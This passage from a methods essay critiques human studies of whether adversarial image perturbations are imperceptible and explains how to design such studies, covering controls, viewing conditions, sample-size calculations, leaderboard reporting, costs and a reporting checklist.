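At 8/255, the volunteers noticed the change in at least a fifth of the pairs, regardless of how they answered when they saw no change. Xu and colleagues describe this budget as a mixture of partial detection and low perception, which is fair. The result for 4/255 is compatible with both almost no detection and detection in a third of the pairs.

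Xu and colleagues report no identical pairs, which would settle the matter by showing how often people pick a side when there is nothing to see. If volunteers picked a side for 70% of identical pairs, guessing alone would explain the 35%. If they did so for 10%, they must have noticed the change in about 32% of the altered pairs. The students in the study by Liu and colleagues rarely called identical pairs different, which suggests that people who see nothing usually say so. But the question "Which image is perturbed?" implies that one of them is, and that may have pushed the volunteers into guessing.

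Xu and colleagues also convert the results to Z-scores, using a standard model for comparisons between two items. The scores are 1.23, 0.28 and −0.39, close to the values of the function z at the three accuracies, so zero corresponds to 50% correct. Their analysis thus has two chance levels, 33% for the accuracies and 50% for the Z-scores. They take the negative score at 4/255 as confirmation that nobody could tell the images apart. But if zero meant pure guessing, a negative score would mean people did worse than guessing. A simpler explanation is that many people answered "same".

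The 780 judgments also provide only about as much evidence as 360 independent ones. Xu and colleagues report the standard deviation of the Z-scores as a measure of how far participants agreed, and at 8/255 it is 0.34. If all participants had been equally perceptive, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.23 with 30 pairs each. The variance is therefore about twice what independent answers would give. A 95% interval based on differences between people runs from about 56% to 66% correct, compared with 57% to 64% if every judgment counted separately. Both intervals are above 50%, so the finding that people noticed some of the changes at 8/255 still holds.

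At 4/255, the spread is 0.25, hardly more than chance would produce, so treating the judgments as independent does little harm there. The photographs are a bigger limitation. The 30 pairs at each budget show only ten people, so recruiting more volunteers would not reveal how visible the noise is on other faces.

Because the study tests three budgets in the same way, the rise in detection is easy to see. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that the noise at 16/255 is visible, and they use 4/255, the least visible of the three, in their main experiments. To show that 4/255 is imperceptible, they would need identical pairs and an equivalence test like the one Fazlija and colleagues use.

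### A preference score that is not about preference

In *AUV-Fusion*, Ling, Wang and colleagues (2025) alter product photographs so that a shopping site recommends the product more often. They showed 100 volunteers 50 pairs of original and altered photographs and asked them to identify the original in each pair. After five practice trials, the volunteers saw each pair for five seconds, to match the time a shopper typically spends on a product.

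Ling and colleagues use a "user preference score", the number of times people selected an image divided by the number of times it appeared. They interpret a score of 0.5 as complete indistinguishability and report scores close to 0.5 for their attack.

The volunteers were asked to find the original photograph, so the score is better evidence of whether they could tell the photographs apart than its name suggests. If they had been asked which photograph they preferred, a score of 0.5 would not show that the two looked the same. Shoppers may like a blue shirt and a green shirt equally well and still easily tell them apart. The volunteers also had to choose one photograph and could not answer "same".

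A volunteer can see that two photographs differ without knowing which is the original. For example, if an attack makes a jacket slightly warmer in colour, the volunteer may notice the difference at once but not know which colour the seller's camera recorded. A score of 0.5 at identifying the original therefore supports the claim that an altered photograph can pass for the original, which is probably what a dishonest seller needs. To show that the change is invisible, the researchers would have to ask whether the photographs differ, or show the original first and ask which of the two matches it.

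An average of 0.5 can also hide consistent choices. Suppose the attack makes half of the photographs look more natural than the originals and the other half less natural. Volunteers could then pick the altered version 80% of the time in the first group and 20% of the time in the second, and the average would still be 0.5. Ling and colleagues have the data to check for this. If the 100 people judging each pair were choosing at random, the altered version would get between 40% and 60% of the votes in about 95% of the pairs. A much wider spread would mean that people could see the changes, even if the average was 0.5.

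Variation between photographs also affects how precise the average is. If all 5,000 judgments were independent, the average would have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. But if the scores for individual pairs had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error for a new set of 50 photographs would be about 2.8 points. Showing the same 50 pairs to more volunteers would not reduce that error much.

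## How to run a study that could support the claim

Engineers who compress photographs, like attackers, want to change an image without anyone noticing. They call a successful result "visually lossless" and have written standards for testing it. Most of the advice in those standards also applies to adversarial perturbations.

The term "visually lossless" has the same weakness as "imperceptible". *Perspectives on the definition of visually lossless quality* (Allison, Brunnström and colleagues, 2018) reports that it has no widely accepted definition and suggests several levels of visually lossless quality, each tied to the type of test used to establish it.

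### Stating the claim

Before collecting any data, researchers should write down what they mean by imperceptible, who the observers are, how they will view the images, and what margin of error is acceptable. For example:

> When adults with normal vision compare an image altered by this attack at 4/255 with its original for up to four seconds, they pick out the altered image less than 55% of the time.

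The margin serves the same purpose as in SCOOTER's equivalence test. If observers notice the change in a share p of trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy is 0.5 + p/2, so 55% accuracy means they notice it in 10% of trials. Someone who considers 10% too high needs a tighter margin and many more trials.

Researchers shouldn't take the margin from compression research, where the limits are looser. Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026), in *JPEG AIC2026*, give the common definition of one just noticeable difference as the lowest level of distortion that observers have a 50% chance of perceiving. Mikhailiuk, Ye and Mantiuk (2021), in *The effect of display brightness and viewing distance*, use a stricter limit, the point where 25% of observers can detect the compression. Both limits are sensible for choosing a file size, but under either one, a perturbation could be called imperceptible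 when half or a quarter of viewers could see it.

### Drawing the images

Researchers should sample at random from all the images on which the attack succeeded, using the same perturbation budget and models as the paper's reported success rate. If the paper reports 90% success at 16/255, a test of images altered at 4/255 doesn't support the claim that those attacks are imperceptible. If the paper covers several models, researchers should sample from each, because a model that is harder to fool may require larger changes. Publishing the random seed lets readers check that nobody picked the best-looking examples.

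Attacks often calculate pixel values more finely than an ordinary image file can store. Researchers should therefore save each altered image as a lossless 8-bit file, check that it still fools the model, and show observers that same file.

A random sample may contain few of the pictures on which a perturbation is easiest to see. Jenadeleh and colleagues mention that compression flaws stand out in smooth areas, text, faces and edges. The ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, considers it essential to include such critical material in its standard *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), because results from easy pictures can't be extrapolated to hard ones. Researchers could add a second set of difficult pictures, but they should report it separately, since mixing it with the random sample would make the average meaningless.

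### Choosing the task

To test a claim of strict invisibility, a study should show observers the original, labelled as such, above an exact copy and the altered version, and have them pick the altered one. Because they must choose, any reluctance to report a difference doesn't affect their score.

Mikhailiuk and colleagues showed observers three identical originals and one compressed version in random order, so a guess at which was compressed had a 25% chance of being right. Observers also had to click where they saw the flaw. In one photograph they clicked on different places, including sky, trees, grass and people, which helps explain why some were much better than others at detecting the compression. Attack researchers could use clicks to learn where in an image people notice a perturbation.

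Some image compression tests include a "Not sure" button. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* cites evidence that the button makes the task less tiring without distorting the relationship between the size of a change and people's answers. That is a good reason to offer it when ranking compression methods, but to support a claim of invisibility, researchers should still make anyone who presses it choose an answer, because people who feel unsure may be right more often than chance.

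Researchers also have to decide whether to make the perturbation easier to see. *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression* (2025) describes a method that does this for compression flaws by enlarging the picture, doubling every pixel difference, and alternating the original and compressed versions ten times a second. If observers couldn't detect an attack's perturbations under these conditions, the claim that they are imperceptible would have very strong support. Detecting them wouldn't show that people can see them under normal conditions, since doubling the differences turns a change of 4 steps into one of 8.

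If the claim is only that nobody would suspect the image, observers should see one image at a time, half of the images should be altered, and no one should see both versions of the same photograph. Researchers can compare the hit rate with the false-alarm rate, or collect ratings and use SCOOTER's equivalence test. If people truly flag 20% of both altered and unaltered images, showing that they flag less than 30% of the altered ones takes about 275 independent judgments for each kind of image, using a one-sided test at the 5% level with a 90% chance of success.

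### Adding controls

A session for one observer in the forced-choice test could look like this:

| Images to choose between | Trials | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Altered image and exact copy | 50 | To measure whether people can see the perturbation |
| Image with random noise and exact copy | 10 | To compare the attack with noise of equal size |
| Obviously changed image and exact copy | 8 | To check that the observer is paying attention |
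| Two exact copies | 6 | To check for side preferences and accidental clues |

A study can include pairs of identical images, with the software labeling one image in each pair "altered" without showing observers the label. If observers pick that image as the altered one much more than half the time, something other than the picture is revealing the label, such as a delay in loading the file. In a test that asks whether two images are the same, identical pairs also provide the false-alarm rate.

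Researchers can use the obvious changes to identify people who aren't looking. If they keep only observers who get at least seven of the eight right, someone guessing at random has a 3.5% chance of being kept. For studies with rating scales, Fazlija and colleagues also recommend excluding people who average 2.5 seconds or less per image or give the same answer at least 11 times in a row. Researchers should set these rules in advance and never base them on answers about the attack. Obvious changes should also be rare, because observers may learn to ignore anything fainter.

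Passing this check shows that an observer was paying attention, but the screen might still be too dim to show a faint change. Researchers could therefore alter a few of the control images only slightly, at a strength that a pilot group usually noticed. If observers in the main study miss those too, their failure to see the attack is weak evidence that it is imperceptible.

Comparing the attack with random noise of the same size shows whether the perturbation's pattern matters or only its size. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji draws random noise for each altered image and rescales it to the same L2 length as the perturbation. Researchers could instead flip the sign of each entry in the attacker's perturbation at random, which preserves its length in every Lp norm and the amount of change at each pixel but destroys the pattern. Both methods can produce values below 0 or above 255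 that need clipping, so researchers should measure the lengths again afterwards. If people notice the attack more often than the noise, a size limit based on random noise would be too high.

### Fixing the viewing conditions

Mikhailiuk and colleagues measured how screen brightness and viewing distance affect people's ability to spot image compression. They tested 19 people on 20 photographs, shown at the typical brightness of a computer monitor and of a dimmed phone, from 40 and 80 centimetres away. People were best at spotting compression on the bright screen at the shorter distance and worst on the dim screen at the longer one. Brightness seemed to matter more than distance, but the effect varied between photographs. Flaws in bright, smooth areas such as sky remained fairly easy to see even on the dim screen.

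Distance matters because it determines how large each pixel appears. ISO/IEC's *Evaluation procedure for nearly lossless coding* (2020) calculates the viewing distance D from the width of the screen W, the number of pixels across it N, and the desired number of pixels per degree of vision, PPD:

D = W / (N × tan(1°/PPD))

On a 27-inch monitor about 60 centimetres wide and 2,560 pixels across, a viewer sees 60 pixels per degree from 80 centimetres away and 30 from 40 centimetres. ISO/IEC uses 30 pixels per degree for ordinary images because people tend to sit closer to computers and phones than to televisions.

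At 60 pixels per degree, a CIFAR-10 image covers about half a degree, roughly the width of the full moon. Most studies will have to enlarge such images, and the scaling method affects the result. Copying each pixel into a square block keeps the original values, while smoother methods blend neighbouring pixels and can soften the perturbation. Larger photographs need no scaling, and Mikhailiuk and colleagues showed theirs at the screen's native resolution.

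The screen must also be able to display the change. ISO/IEC's rules for high-dynamic-range images require a monitor that can show at least as many bits per colour as the images contain. The same precaution makes sense for a perturbation of only one or two steps out of 255.

An online study can't control these conditions, but it can record some of them. The software can read the browser's zoom level, and participants can resize a rectangle on the screen to match a bank card, which shows how large the images appear. A dim or distant screen usually hides faint changes, so a perturbation that online participants miss might still be visible in a laboratory. If they do see it, that is good evidence that it is visible.

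### Choosing and training observers

A study needs to recruit ordinary users if its claim is about ordinary users, and people who know what to look for if it claims that an attack would survive an inspection. The ITU recommends using at least 15 observers and calling any smaller study "informal". It also recommends testing observers' eyesight and colour vision, and excludes anyone who helped develop the system. ISO/IEC treats age as relevant to the result, so a study of students in their twenties doesn't support a claim about everyone.

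To test a claim of strict invisibility, researchers should give observers every reasonable advantage, including examples of the attack's typical patterns. If trained observers can't find the change when comparing an image with its original, casual viewers are very unlikely to notice it. The ITU says that training should use different pictures from the test, with flaws that are about as easy to see. ISO/IEC has observers practise on control images and repeat each one until they get it right.

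According to the ITU, sessions should last no more than half an hour and start with about five trials that don't count. The order of trials should be random. Nobody should see the same photograph at two perturbation strengths, because an observer who has found the change once knows where to look the next time. Borji also uses this rule.

ISO/IEC limits viewing to four seconds per pair of still images. A person checking a dataset could take much longer, so a study of claims about such a person should set a longer limit or none.

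### Working out the number of trials

Suppose researchers want to show that accuracy is below 55%. If it is truly 50%, they want a 90% chance of success, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The standard formula for the number of independent trials is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05²

which gives about 857. The two numbers in brackets come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% level and the 90% chance. The 0.25 is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer when accuracy is 50%, and 0.05 is the distance from 50% to the margin.

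The formula assumes that every trial is independent, but answers from the same person are not. If each person completes k trials and the correlation between any two of their answers is ρ, researchers have to multiply the number of trials by

1 + (k − 1)ρ

With 50 trials per person and a correlation of 0.02, this factor is 1.98. The study then needs about 1,700 trials, or 34 people.

| Margin | Share of trials in which people notice the change | Independent trials | People, at 50 trials each |
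|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 215 | 9 |
| 55% | 10% | 857 | 34 |
| 52% | 4% | 5,353 | 212 |
| 51% | 2% | 21,410 | 848 |

A correlation of 0.02 means that people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The differences could be larger. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the spread between volunteers at 8/255 implies a correlation of about 0.04, which would raise the number of people needed from 34 to 51. A pilot study can give a better estimate of the correlation.

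The claim passes if observers give at most 887 correct answers in 1,700 trials, or 52.2%. If their true accuracy is 52%, the claim will pass only a little more than half the time, even though 52% is below the margin. Researchers who expect a perturbation to be slightly visible should recruit more people. They should also check that accuracy isn't below 45%, since people who are consistently wrong can see a difference but are mistaken about which image is the original.

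The study also needs a variety of images. If all 34 people saw the same 50 images, and answers about the same image were also correlated at 0.02, the factor would rise from 1.98 to about 2.6. Giving each person a different random selection of images avoids most of this increase.

A choice between four images requires fewer trials. If people notice the change in 10% of trials and guess in the rest, they will be right 32.5% of the time, compared with 25% for pure guessing. Showing that their accuracy is below 32.5% takes about 300 independent trials instead of 857, though each trial takes longer.

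### Looking for images that stand out

Average accuracy, like SCOOTER's average ratings, can hide a few obviously altered images. If everyone could see the change in one image out of ten and nobody could see it in the other nine, accuracy would be 55%. Even if observers in the study of 1,700 trials scored exactly 50%, the upper limit on their true accuracy would be 52.8%, so up to 5.6% of the images could still be obvious to everyone.

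A claim about nearly all images therefore needs its own test. Since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%, researchers who find no visible changes in 299 randomly chosen images can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the attack's images have visible changes. To allow for one image with a visible change, they need a sample of 473.

This test is demanding. If the true share is 0.5%, half the permitted level, a sample of 299 images has only a 22% chance of containing no visible perturbations.

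Each image also needs judgments from many people, because one answer is weak evidence of whether the change is visible. Someone who can't see the change and has to choose between two images will still guess right half the time, so if 300 invisible perturbations were judged once each, about 150 would seem to have been detected. A single wrong answer is equally weak evidence that a perturbation is invisible, because another observer might have noticed it.

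Suppose researchers count a change as visible if at least half of viewers notice it. Viewers choosing among four images will be right at least 62.5% of the time when the change is visible, and 25% of the time when no one notices it. If 20 different people judge each image, researchers could retest every image that gets 10 or more correct answers. A change that no one notices has only a 1.4% chance of being retested, while one that half of viewers notice has a 92% chance.

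About 100 new judgments are enough for each retest, since researchers would expect about 25 correct answers if the change is invisible and at least 62 if it is visible. They should leave the first 20 answers out of the retest, because they chose the image for its high score on those answers.

Since the first round misses up to 8% of visible images, the sample has to grow from 299 to about 330. With 20 judgments each and four or five retests, the study needs about 7,000 judgments, or 140 people at 50 trials each. That is also more than enough data to test the average, so researchers who can run a study this size don't need a separate one for the average.

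A stricter definition of visibility requires more judgments per image. If researchers use the 25% limit from the compression study by Mikhailiuk and colleagues, they will identify only a little over a third of the images at that limit with a first round of 20 judgments per image, but nearly nine in ten with about 60.

### What a leaderboard could add

Leaderboard maintainers could measure how often people notice a perturbation at each budget, once for each dataset and type of attack, and publish the results as a curve. Researchers shouldn't have to repeat this measurement for every paper that uses a budget such as 8/255.

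Compression researchers already produce such curves. Jenadeleh and colleagues describe the satisfied user ratio, the share of observers who don't perceive the distortion at a given level. Researchers estimate it by measuring each observer's threshold and fitting a curve to the results. If thresholds for one attack follow a normal distribution with average μ and standard deviation σ, the share of people who can see a perturbation of size ε is

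P(ε) = Φ((ε − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the proportion of the standard normal curve below a given value. For example, if the average threshold were 6 steps and the standard deviation 2, about 2% of people would see the perturbation at 2 steps, 16% at 4 and 84% at 8. These numbers are invented, but a real curve would let readers choose their own standard instead of accepting one word for every budget. Readers would also need to know how much the curves differ between images.

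Such a curve covers only one type of attack, so the leaderboard's maintainers could also show people a sample of the changes that its own attacks find. The current CIFAR-10 leader classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, and the attacks make it misclassify about another 20% of the test images. If people couldn't see the change in 30% of those, the model would fail on invisible changes for at least 6% of the test set, and its accuracy against such changes would be at most 87.7%.

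Because AutoAttack may use the full budget, the maintainers should first shrink each successful perturbation as far as they can while it still fools the model. Otherwise the study would underestimate how often the model fails on invisible changes.

A leaderboard for attacks could include visibility as well as success, so that an attack couldn't rise in the ranking just by making larger changes. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw and colleagues plotted each attack by how often it fooled a model trained to resist it and how well people spotted its changes. Among the five attacks that didn't use LPIPS, the L2 attack was the strongest for a given level of visibility.

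If nobody has tested visibility, the leaderboard can easily include a note such as "Accuracy under changes of up to 8/255 per colour value (visibility not tested)".

### Cost and the case for label preservation

The study of average accuracy would cost roughly £120. A session of about 80 short trials, with instructions and vision checks, should take 15 minutes, so paying 34 people SCOOTER's rate of £9 an hour would cost £77. Fees and excluded participants add about 60% to the basic pay in SCOOTER's budget. The study of 330 images would cost about £670 if the four-image trials lengthened the session to 20 minutes. RobustBench has four rankings with L-infinity or L2 budgets, so testing one attack for each this way would cost less than £3,000. A laboratory study would cost more, and both kinds take time for planning and ethical approval.

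A benchmark's maintainers can reasonably skip such a study, because their budgets only have to preserve the image's correct label. But a paper can't rely on that reason if it cites the benchmark's budget as evidence that people can't see the attack.

Label preservation also needs evidence from people. Observers would see an altered image by itself and name the object, and researchers would compare their answers with those that other people gave for the original. The comparison is necessary because people also misread unaltered pictures. Borji notes that people are much less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than on handwritten digits. As with visibility, if a random sample of about 300 altered images contained none whose usual label had changed, the label would have changed in at most 1% of the attack's images. Several people would again need to name the object in each image, since any one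 of them could make a mistake.

Maintainers who rely on label preservation should test for it and drop the word "imperceptible". Keeping the word requires testing whether people can see the perturbations.

### Reporting checklist

The ITU asks for the fullest possible description of the images, observers and methods, down to the make and model of the screen. For a study of adversarial perturbations, a paper should report:

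- the exact claim and the margin, with evidence that the researchers fixed both before collecting data
- the attack, its budget, the models it fooled, and its success rate at that budget
- how the researchers sampled the images, how many there were, and the random seed
- the file format, and whether the saved images still fooled the model
- the question and the possible answers, in the words that observers saw
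- whether observers could see the original, and for how long
- the screen, brightness, viewing distance and scaling, or what an online study recorded instead
- how many observers took part, their ages and relevant experience, and how the researchers trained them
- the exclusion rules and how many people each rule removed
- results for identical pairs or unaltered images, obvious changes and random noise
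- the calculation behind the sample size, including the assumed correlation between one person's answers
- the average result, with a confidence interval that allows for differences between people and between images
- the number of images that people could reliably detect, and the upper limit this sets for all of the attack's images
- every altered image, its original, and the individual answers, so that other researchers can repeat the analysis
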